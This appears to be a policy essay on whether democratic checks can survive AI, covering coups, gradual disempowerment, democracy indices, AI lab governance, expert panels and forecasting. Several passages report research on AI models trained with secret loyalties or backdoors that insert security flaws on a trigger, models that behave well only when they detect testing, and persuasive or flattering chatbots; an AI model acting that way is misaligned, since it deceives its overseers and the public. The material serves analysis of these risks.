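On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. The special forces commander did not drag its members out, though he later testified that Yoon had told him to. Parliamentary staff piled furniture against the doors while 190 members gathered inside and voted unanimously to end martial law, and the soldiers left. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, and noted that parliament had been able to vote because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

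### Why people can stop a ruler

Yoon failed because he needed other people to cooperate. Rulers need soldiers to enforce their orders, officials to run the administration, workers to run the economy and taxpayers to fund the government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence may do more than elections to make states serve their citizens. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its secret police with people, who may refuse an order or join a coup.

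A clerk who disobeys alone rarely achieves much, because somebody more obedient gets the job, so everyone wants some sign that others will refuse too. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that constitutions can provide this sign by setting limits that everyone can see a ruler break. A court has no army, but when it rules an order unlawful, thousands of officials learn this at the same moment. An election shows how much support each side has and gives the losers a reason to wait for the next one instead of fighting.

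Breaking the rules is also harder when it takes more people. Suppose each officer in a plot is 95% likely to obey, and they all decide independently. The chance that all of them obey is 77% if the plot needs five officers, but below 1% if it needs a hundred. Real officers watch each other, and many join whichever side they expect to win, so plots succeed more often than they would if officers decided independently. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded.

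### Replacing the people who might refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize power.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only the head of state. This may not look like a plot, because armies and ministries will have ordinary reasons to automate, such as cost and speed. But if engineers build the systems to follow any order from the top, each replacement removes someone who might have refused an unlawful order. A thousand drones that run the same model are also a much weaker safeguard than a thousand soldiers, because the drones will probably all make the same decision.

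The AI's loyalty could also be secret. An AI company's chief executive, or a few of its engineers, might train a model that seems to obey the law but works for them. That model could then help train its successors to have the same loyalty. Armies and governments might come to depend on successors that the people behind the first model could control.

Researchers have built small versions of secret loyalties by training hidden behaviour into AI models. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In another Anthropic experiment, in 2025, four teams looked for a hidden aim that the company had trained into a model. Three found it. The fourth, which could use the model but not examine its weights or training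 data, did not. Auditors with full access may therefore be able to find a secret loyalty, but most customers of AI companies have no better access than the team that failed.

Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's. People plotting to seize power normally have to recruit strategists, hackers and weapons designers, any of whom might inform on them. The leaders of an AI company, or the officials in charge of a government project, could get the same work from thousands of copies of a model without telling any colleagues.

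Davidson and his co-authors propose training AI to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders search for secret loyalties, and ensuring that no small group has sole use of the strongest systems. Military AI would follow only lawful orders, as soldiers are supposed to. Such a system could be a better check than a soldier in one respect, because nobody can bribe it or threaten its family. But whoever controls its training can train it not to refuse, probably much faster than a dictator could find an obedient army.

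### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in which nobody seizes power. A company replaces workers with AI because its competitors are doing so. Workers have received about 60% of American output for over a century. As their share falls, they have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. The government collects more of its taxes from AI profits and less from wages, so it has less reason to invest in people's education or listen to their complaints. Meanwhile, ministers ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean.

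Elections could continue throughout a gradual disempowerment, and people might even be richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this milder outcome relative disempowerment, and they fear that it could become absolute if AI systems outbid people for land and energy. A coup gives courts and crowds something definite to resist, whereas gradual disempowerment might never involve an unlawful order, and each step could seem reasonable to the person taking it. People who noticed the problem might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but AI companies would also be using their growing wealth to influence it.

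The closest existing parallel is a state funded by oil. Its rulers need less tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich, which Kulveit and colleagues think makes such states less responsive. The evidence for this is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing oil income did not generally make them more autocratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. However, oil replaces only citizens' taxes. Norway still needs Norwegians to work as police officers, soldiers and civil servants, and AI could eventually do that work too.

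*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a fair challenge, because mass unemployment might bring strikes, riots or a new government long before people lost their influence. Strikes would have to come early, though, while employers still needed the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

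### How democratic checks are performing

AI has hardly begun to replace soldiers and officials, so the recent record of democracies shows how well these checks work while leaders still need people in those roles.

The largest set of measurements comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem combines country ratings from over 4,200 scholars and other experts into several indices. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties, and the ability of parliaments and courts to restrain the government. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. Of these 44, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of the 28 no longer are.

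V-Dem's democracy rating for the United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in one year, the country's largest drop in data going back to 1789. Nord and colleagues calculate that a comparable decline took more than four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán and about a decade in Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The rating for Congress's ability to restrain the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the rating for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. In 2025 President Trump signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters. He also dismissed the independent inspectors at at least 17 government agencies. The ratings for elections did not change, but V-Dem updates most of them only in election years, so the 2025 figures still describe the 2024 vote.

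Nord and colleagues write that democracy for the average person is back at its 1978 level. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators criticise parts of this analysis in a commentary printed in the same report. The 1978 figure weights countries by population, so India and the United States count heavily. If every country counts equally, the world is back at its 1995 level, and the average score fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025. The change that year was statistically significant in only four of 179 countries. The four critics consider some of the report's language inflated, but they agree about the size of the American decline.

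A more basic objection is that experts may have become gloomier while democracy stayed much the same. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) looked at facts that need less judgement, such as how often governing parties do well in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. Defenders of the expert ratings reply that they have tested for growing pessimism and found none, and that even apparently objective facts have to be interpreted. A leader might also weaken the press and courts without yet changing any election result. Little and Meng's finding is a good reason to doubt claims of a worldwide collapse, but some individual democracies did break down.

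### Whether declining democracies recover

According to V-Dem's *U-turns*, 54% of democracies have stayed democratic since 1994 without any backsliding. Researchers disagree about the prospects of the others, largely because they measure recovery differently. Somer and McCoy (2026) ask whether countries regained the quality of democracy they had before, while Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, ask whether countries that returned to democracy remained democratic.

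| Research | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nord and colleagues | Declines in the current worldwide wave, including in countries that were already autocracies | About 70% went into reverse |
| V-Dem | Democracies that began to decline | About 80% broke down, and about half of those recovered soon afterwards |
| Somer and McCoy | 25 countries that have backslid since 1990 | Four regained their original quality, and only Sri Lanka has kept it for over five years |
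| Bianchi and colleagues | Countries that went from democracy to authoritarian rule and back since 1994 | Almost none sustained the recovery |

Nic Cheeseman said in an interview with Spokane Public Radio (*after backsliding democracy often comes back weaker and more fragile*, 2026) that 90% of democratic recoveries fail, and that he and his colleagues had checked whether recoveries lasted five years. V-Dem's figures suggest that if 100 democracies began to decline, about 80 would break down and 40 would soon recover. At Cheeseman's failure rate, only four of those 40 recoveries would last. This rough calculation shows how recovery can be both common and unreliable, although the two teams define recovery differently.

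Even individual countries are hard to classify. Somer and McCoy include Poland among the four that regained their former quality, while Nord and colleagues place it below its 2015 level.

Recoveries from democratic decline fail partly because new governments have an incentive to keep the powers their predecessors took. A government that inherited a police force automated with AI might find it just as useful as its predecessor did. Democracies are more likely to survive a decline if their courts can restrain the government. Wealth helps prevent a decline but does not seem to help a democracy survive one.

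Elections can still remove a leader who has weakened most other checks. In April 2026, Hungarian voters ended Viktor Orbán's 16 years in power, although his government had long dominated the media. Officials counted the votes, Orbán conceded, and nobody ordered the army to intervene.

### Who holds the computing power

Control over AI depends on computing power as well as on political office and military force. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so two governments can regulate that share through their own laws.

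Ownership has also moved from public bodies to companies. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that companies' share of the computing power in such clusters rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. Their data covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the change is large, and because of it most universities and public agencies cannot build a model to rival the companies' best or repeat their largest experiments. A government could still seize a data centre if it had people who could run it.

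### Boards and trusts

OpenAI was supposed to have an unusually strong internal check. In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled the company, had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive without shareholders' approval. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman but could not run an AI company without its staff. He returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left. A law firm later concluded that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not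 required his removal.

The employees' refusal to cooperate decided the outcome, as the soldiers' reluctance had helped to do in Seoul. This time, however, it protected the chief executive from the board meant to check him. The board also weakened its position by explaining so little. If AI had already been doing most of OpenAI's research, the employees' threat to resign would have mattered less, and whoever controlled access to the models might have won.

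In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which has to balance profit against a public purpose, and removed the limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, negotiated conditions, including one that lets a safety committee of the foundation stop the release of a model. But at the time of the change, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly be supervising themselves.

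Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees own no shares in the company and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, which gave its appointees a majority of the board. A majority of directors can dismiss the chief executive.

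The trust has used its power to appoint directors, but no public dispute has shown whether those directors would overrule Anthropic's management. A sufficiently large majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This protects the company if the trustees act foolishly, but the trust could also lose its powers in the kind of conflict with investors it was created to withstand. If the trust did dismiss the chief executive, the directors would, like OpenAI's, need the employees to stay.

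Some other developers lack even these checks. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, so he can replace any director who opposes him. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes at Google's parent company.

### Competing firms, federal states and courts

A coup in a large democracy would still be difficult. Several companies have similar AI, so none has the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear. In the United States, the states run elections, hundreds of courts can rule against the government, and millions of people work for it directly or indirectly.

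Competition between AI companies is a safeguard while the gap between them is only a few months. If one company's model began to attack government computers, other companies' models could help defend them. But AI that speeds up its own development could widen the gap, and a company could conceal its lead by keeping its best model for internal use. Competition also offers less protection against a government that can choose among the companies. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. OpenAI said its contract contained similar limits. Anthropic went to court, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the measures against it.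 Anthropic's refusal inconvenienced the government, but it could have stopped the government's plans only if the other companies had refused too.

Federalism has held up better. The Justice Department asked nearly every state for voter records and sued the 24 that refused, according to Nord and colleagues. Courts have blocked many parts of a presidential order that would have changed how states run elections. A president who wanted to rig a national election would need to enlist or control officials in many states, some of them run by the other party. States can also regulate AI companies, although in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

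Courts have slowed the American government but have not always stopped it. Four federal judges ruled for law firms that Trump had punished for representing his opponents. When the Supreme Court struck down many of his tariffs, he imposed a new 10% tariff under another law. Nord and colleagues also report that the administration has disobeyed some court orders. A judge can hold an official in contempt, but the judge relies on other officials to collect the fine or make the arrest.

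Running a state takes many people, which is probably the strongest reason to think concentrated power can be contained, and also the one AI most directly threatens. More than 300,000 employees left the American government in 2025, through layoffs and voluntary departures. About 70% of the lawyers in the Justice Department's civil rights division left after the administration changed its priorities. Resigning is a weak form of refusal if a leader can appoint a loyal replacement, and it would be weaker still if an AI system could take over the job immediately.

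AI will not replace workers in every job at once. It can already draft documents and search records, but arresting a crowd still takes many police officers. Soldiers and police may therefore be able to obstruct a government by refusing orders for years after clerks and lawyers have lost that leverage. Surveillance could weaken even this protection, because a government that identified a protest's organisers beforehand would need only enough officers to arrest them at home.

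### Checks that do not need obedience

Most existing checks would weaken if AI took over the work of the state, but they would not all fail in the same way.

| Check | Who has to cooperate today | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing orders | Soldiers, police and officials | The check disappears when AI replaces them, unless the AI also refuses |
| Strikes and tax boycotts | Workers and taxpayers | The check weakens as AI does more of the work and earns more of the income |
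| Courts and elections | Officials who enforce rulings and count votes | The procedures may survive while a ruler ignores the results |
| Company boards and trusts | Staff who carry out the board's decisions | Employees matter less, and control of the computers matters more |
| Rivals with their own AI | A small number of people on each side | The check survives as long as no rival gets far ahead |
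| Technical locks that need several keys | The keyholders | The check survives until somebody gets round the lock |

A state government, a competing company or a foreign power with its own chips and models could resist someone whose AI obeyed every order, without relying on that person's soldiers or employees to disobey. This is the best argument for keeping computing power divided among several groups, though dividing it also brings dangers of racing and misuse.

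A lock that needs several keyholders could prevent one executive from retraining a military model or copying its weights, even if all the guards in the building were loyal to that executive. The security of the internet's address system already depends on a master key that can be used only when at least three of seven keyholders take part. A ruler could threaten the keyholders, so they would be safer if they lived under different governments. The lock would also be useless if somebody could build another data centre without one.

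Binding limits on a president's power and well-armed rivals both have to be in place early. A president can be made to accept these checks while soldiers and taxpayers are still needed, but has little reason to agree afterward.

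## Can societies reason together well enough?

People would have to agree on early checks while the danger was still only a forecast. No one knows enough about AI, armies, courts and markets to make that forecast alone, so groups have to make it. Groups sometimes judge far better or far worse than their members.

### When a majority is right

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how reliable a majority is. Suppose 101 people vote on a question that has a right answer, such as whether a new AI model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and they make their mistakes independently, so one person's error doesn't make anybody else's more likely. The chance that exactly k of them are right is

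C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k)

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 101. The majority is right whenever k is at least 51, and adding up the chances for every k from 51 to 101 gives about 98%. Eleven such voters would manage only 75%, and three would manage 65%.

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to people voting independently between two options. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right if each voter is usually right, but less likely if each is usually wrong. If each of 101 voters has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

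Independence is harder to achieve than 60% accuracy. Suppose all 101 voters rely on the same safety tests. In four cases out of five, the tests are sound and each voter is right 65% of the time. In the fifth, the model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, and each voter is right 40% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is now right only about 80% of the time. Even a million voters would do no better, because the majority is nearly always wrong when the tests are misleading.

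Copying has a similar effect. If the 101 voters just repeat what five independent commentators tell them, and the commentators have roughly equal followings, the majority is right 68% of the time, because the vote combines only five independent opinions.

Discussion can make collective judgment more accurate because people correct each other, even though they also come to share mistakes. In a 2018 experiment by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, 5,180 people in Buenos Aires estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual guesses. The groups hadn't talked to each other, so their errors were still largely independent.

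### Asking the experts

Few people can judge for themselves whether an AI model is dangerous, so governments usually start by asking scientists. The best-known international body for this is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024* (2024) describes its procedure. Experts comment on the first draft of a report, experts and governments on the second, and governments on the last. Delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

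A government that has approved every line of a summary can't easily dismiss it later. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* notes that people credit the panel's fifth assessment with informing the temperature goals of the 2015 Paris Agreement. But the same procedure lets a few governments delay the work. Governments agreed on a timetable within two years for each of the first six assessments, but they still haven't agreed on one for the seventh, which began in July 2023.

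Many countries want all three main IPCC reports in 2028, in time for a worldwide review of climate policy. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want two of them later, arguing that researchers and officials in poorer countries need more time. Kari de Pryck of the University of Geneva told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some concerns about inclusion are legitimate. In October 2026, governments failed to agree on the timetable for the sixth time in a row. On 4 December they settled the panel's 2027 budget but put off the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who helps lead the scientific work, called the panel's cheerful press release "misleading" because the work can continue only under very difficult conditions.

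Two newer bodies assess AI, and both gave governments much less control over the text.

| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | United Nations, 1988 | Summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Writers | Hundreds of scientists in three working groups | A team of more than 30 under one chair | 40 members, serving in a personal capacity |
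| Role of governments | Comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members |
| Pace | Full assessments five to nine years apart | One report a year, with shorter updates | One report a year, with briefs on urgent subjects |

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report. The published list of countries with advisers on the report includes China but not the United States. The report's writers disagree about a great deal, which should make shared errors less likely. They include Sayash Kapoor, who considers AI a normal technology; Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could enable coups; and Raymond Douglas, who helped describe gradual disempowerment.

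The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which founded the UN panel, allows no more than two members of the same nationality or employer and requires all members to disclose conflicts of interest. It also confines the panel to civilian AI, which excludes much of what the great powers fear from each other. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but the appointment of the members in February 2026 was contested. The Associated Press's *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach". The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, has therefore rejected the body meant to give everybody the same facts.

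The two bodies are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to one and members of the other. The United Nations panel also cites the safety report repeatedly. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a young field, but a government that hears the same warning from both should not count it as two separate opinions.

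Neither body recommends policies. Bengio said at the United Nations briefing in July 2026 that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and make it harder for the panel to present evidence. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from 37 countries had to agree on it. A minister who reads such a report as the experts' best guess will probably underestimate how worried they are.

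### Whether assessment can keep up

The UN panel wrote its first report in about a month and a half, while the climate panel's sixth assessment took more than seven years. If the length of tasks that AI can handle kept doubling every four to seven months, it would grow more than 4,000-fold in seven years. Even between annual reports, it would grow three- to eight-fold.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote, based on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently. By September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had issued a brief on a real incident, announced in the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief doesn't show that the earlier judgement was wrong, but a minister who read only Bengio and colleagues' annual report would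 have missed it.

Writing reports faster can't remove the evidence dilemma, because scientists can only summarise evidence that already exists. By the time it exists, the United Nations panel warns, "it might be too late" to act on it. Climate scientists had a similar difficulty, but they could measure carbon dioxide in the air every year and calculate roughly how much warming it would cause. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate what the next model will do.

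Many governments also couldn't check what experts tell them. The panel finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It counts more than 40 kinds of instrument for governing AI but finds little evidence of how well any of them work. Scientists therefore know considerably more about the dangers of AI than about how to address them.

### Experts and superforecasters

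People can still say how likely they think something is when evidence is missing. In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether informed people would agree about the chance of a global disaster. It recruited 80 experts on AI and other dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

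Experts and superforecasters first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams, and then in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's arguments. The organisers offered prizes for good arguments as well as for accuracy. They couldn't score the most important questions until 2100, so they also asked participants to predict each other's answers.

| Forecasts from 2022 (medians) | Superforecasters | AI experts |
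|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Months of discussion hardly brought the two groups closer together, even though the participants were intelligent volunteers who had no industry to protect and were offered a prize for persuading each other. This weakens the case for expecting governments to agree on the danger after enough talks.

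The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed even more. The median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. They spent weeks looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Again neither side moved much, and learning the answer to the best question they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. But much of their disagreement was about timing, since the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm over the next thousand years, and the worried participants saw a 40% chance.

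Events have since settled some of the shorter-term questions. AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI's progress on difficult tests. Across four questions about it, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of about 10%, and the experts about 25%. Across all the subjects the institute could score by 2025, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the best forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the rest. This record is a good reason to distrust low forecasts of AI's abilities, but it doesn't show whose estimate of extinction risk is better.

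Forecasters can also be wrong about the present. In a study the institute published in 2025, biologists and biosecurity experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. They thought it would rise to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems, which most of them didn't expect before 2030. When the institute had a model tested, the model had already reached that level. Although the experts forecast AI progress poorly, they also gave advice that governments could have followed at once. They estimated that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

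The institute now surveys more than 300 experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In the first rounds, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. Repeated surveys of a panel can show within months whether new evidence is bringing people's forecasts closer together, which the 2022 tournament could not do.

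### Forecasts from machines

AI has caught up with good human forecasters on questions that are settled within months. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in the spring of 2025.

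Governments could now have reasonable forecasts on thousands of questions for very little money, which would help with the shortage of expertise that the UN panel describes. But forecasting bots are often built on the same few models, so they may share errors. If every forecast has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error with variance

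σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Averaging ten forecasts cuts the error variance by 90% if their errors are independent. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts cuts it by only 45%, and averaging a million by 50%. A ministry that consulted ten bots with errors this correlated would have the equivalent of fewer than two independent opinions, though it might think it had ten.

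Nobody has shown that skill at forecasting next month's election or oil price carries over to forecasting a disaster that has never happened. Machines and superforecasters both learn from quick feedback, which the most important questions about AI don't provide.

### What citizens conclude when they have time

Even with a perfect forecast, a country would still have to decide how much risk to accept for cheaper medicine or a stronger army. In a democracy that decision belongs to the public, but most people have little reason to study AI policy, since a single vote almost never changes the result. Citizens' assemblies deal with this by choosing a few people at random and giving them time, expert witnesses and the chance to discuss the question together.

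Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent several weekends in 2016 and 2017 considering abortion, a subject politicians had avoided for decades. Many observers were surprised when 64% of the members voted to allow abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly had found a position that most of the country would accept, and its members could state it without fear.

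Deliberative polls measure how discussion changes people's opinions by questioning them before and after it. In 2019 James Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend. They also surveyed a similar group who stayed at home. Republican support for requiring unauthorised immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there fell from about 80% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from about 60% to 20%. On the most divisive proposals, the two parties generally moved closer together.

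These are large changes, and people in both parties gave up positions popular on their own side. But a change of view isn't necessarily an improvement, because the organisers choose the briefing papers and the witnesses. Most political opinions, unlike the guesses about the Eiffel Tower, can't be checked against an agreed answer. And only 500 people took part. The voters who stayed at home still hold their old opinions, and politicians have to win their votes.

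### An AI mediator

AI might make deliberation practical for many more people. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment with an AI system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, mostly in groups of about five.

Each member of a group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system picked the statement with the broadest support. The members then criticised it, and the system produced a revised version.

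Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points, and the revised statements gave weight to minority objections. Most of the human mediators were not professionals, though, so an experienced diplomat might have done better. The system also didn't check facts, so if all five members of a group believe something false, the statement of their common ground will probably include it, and they will still approve of the statement.

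City governments have begun to use related tools. In 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, about a tenth of the city, proposed and voted on some 4,000 ideas for its future, and software from another Google group summarised the results. More than 80% of voters agreed on over half of the ideas. The ideas concerned matters like restaurants and road repairs, where a mistake does little harm and nobody's security is at stake. A public that agrees on those matters could still be bitterly divided over halting AI.

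### Persuasion and accuracy

The same technology can also push people towards a conclusion somebody else has chosen. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest test of this so far, published in *Science* in 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked about politics with one of 19 AI models, which argued for positions on 707 issues. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

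Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions increased persuasiveness by up to 27%. The most persuasive models filled their answers with facts and figures, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. People apparently responded to the amount of evidence without being able to tell how much of it was true.

AI can also change how people feel about candidates. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the effects were around ten points. The participants had volunteered to talk to a chatbot, and in a real campaign most people would close the window or hear from the other side too.

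Whether AI spreads truth or error depends heavily on its instructions. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues found that a conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. In 2026 they reported that a chatbot told to argue for conspiracy theories was about as good at increasing belief as one told to argue against them was at reducing it. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate information made it much less able to increase belief. It is encouraging that a company or a regulator could require this instruction, but someone who wants to deceive people can use an open-weight model and leave it out.

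Chatbots can weaken people's judgement without anyone meaning to persuade them. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that leading models approved of their users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Users who received flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to make up after a quarrel. They also rated those answers higher, so companies have a commercial reason to keep providing them.

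More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations panel. If many of them ask the same few models about politics, they could resemble Condorcet's voters who all rely on the same tests. Accurate models would make everyone better informed, but a mistake in one of them could mislead millions in the same direction. Hannah Waight and colleagues found in 2026 that state control of the media already influences language models' answers, because the models are trained on what governments publish. A country with several independent models, newspapers and universities would be better protected, even if each was slightly less accurate than the best model.

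### Trust in those who decide

Most citizens will never read an expert report or sit in an assembly, so they have to decide whether to trust people who have. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, surveyed nearly 60,000 people in 30 countries in 2023. It found that 39% had high or moderately high trust in their national government, while 44% had little or none. Only 41% thought their government used the best available evidence when making decisions.

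Voters seldom reward governments for preventing a disaster, and low trust makes it even harder to ask them to accept limits on AI on the word of experts. The survey also offers some hope, because 69% of people who felt they had a say in politics trusted the government, compared with 22% of those who didn't. Part of that gap must come from people whose own party was in power. Still, the gap suggests that an assembly on AI could be useful by giving people a say, even if it only confirmed what officials already thought.

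More trust isn't always better, of course. People who distrust a government that ignores evidence are judging it correctly.

### Knowing without acting

At the launch of the UN panel's report, António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, *'The science is here': UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment*). He was right about many harms, such as fraud and fake sexual images, but only partly right about catastrophe, where well-informed people's estimates still differ by a factor of eight, or in some groups by more than a hundred.

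Better knowledge wouldn't necessarily lead to action either. Matti Goldberg, a former UN climate official, told Carbon Brief that faster reports would not change the "fundamental calculations of interest" in climate politics. Governments have had regular climate assessments since 1990, and global emissions are much higher now. France asked 150 randomly chosen citizens to propose fair ways to cut its emissions, and President Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". They made 149 in 2020. Macron rejected three immediately, and parliament weakened many of the others. The citizens had done what was asked of them, so more deliberation would not have helped. They later rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

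For AI, the two kinds of failure call for different remedies, and the forecasts from 2022 help to separate them. Suppose a precaution would halve the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. It would remove 0.19 percentage points of risk by the superforecasters' estimate and 1.5 points by the experts'. Even if we valued humanity's survival at one year of world output, about $110 trillion, which is absurdly low, the precaution would be worth roughly $200 billion to the superforecasters and $1.65 trillion to the experts. If it cost $1 trillion, the two groups would disagree about whether to take it, and more research might settle the argument, but if it cost $50 billion, both would find it worthwhile.

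Running the American government's AI testing centre until 2100 would cost about $6 billion, at the $84 million a year Watney thinks it needs. On the same absurdly low valuation, that would be worth spending even by the superforecasters' estimates if the centre removed just 2% of the risk. Legislators who are unsure whether to halt AI can point to a real disagreement among experts, but that disagreement doesn't explain why they underfund the testing centre.

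## Do dangerous incidents bring action in time?

Many people who doubt that governments will act on a forecast expect them to act after a disaster. American oil policy is an encouraging example. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska and spilled about 40 million litres of oil. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for some 14 years. After the accident it passed a law with no votes against the final version in either house, and President Bush signed it 17 months after the spill. The law made shipowners pay more for spills and phased out single-hulled tankers.

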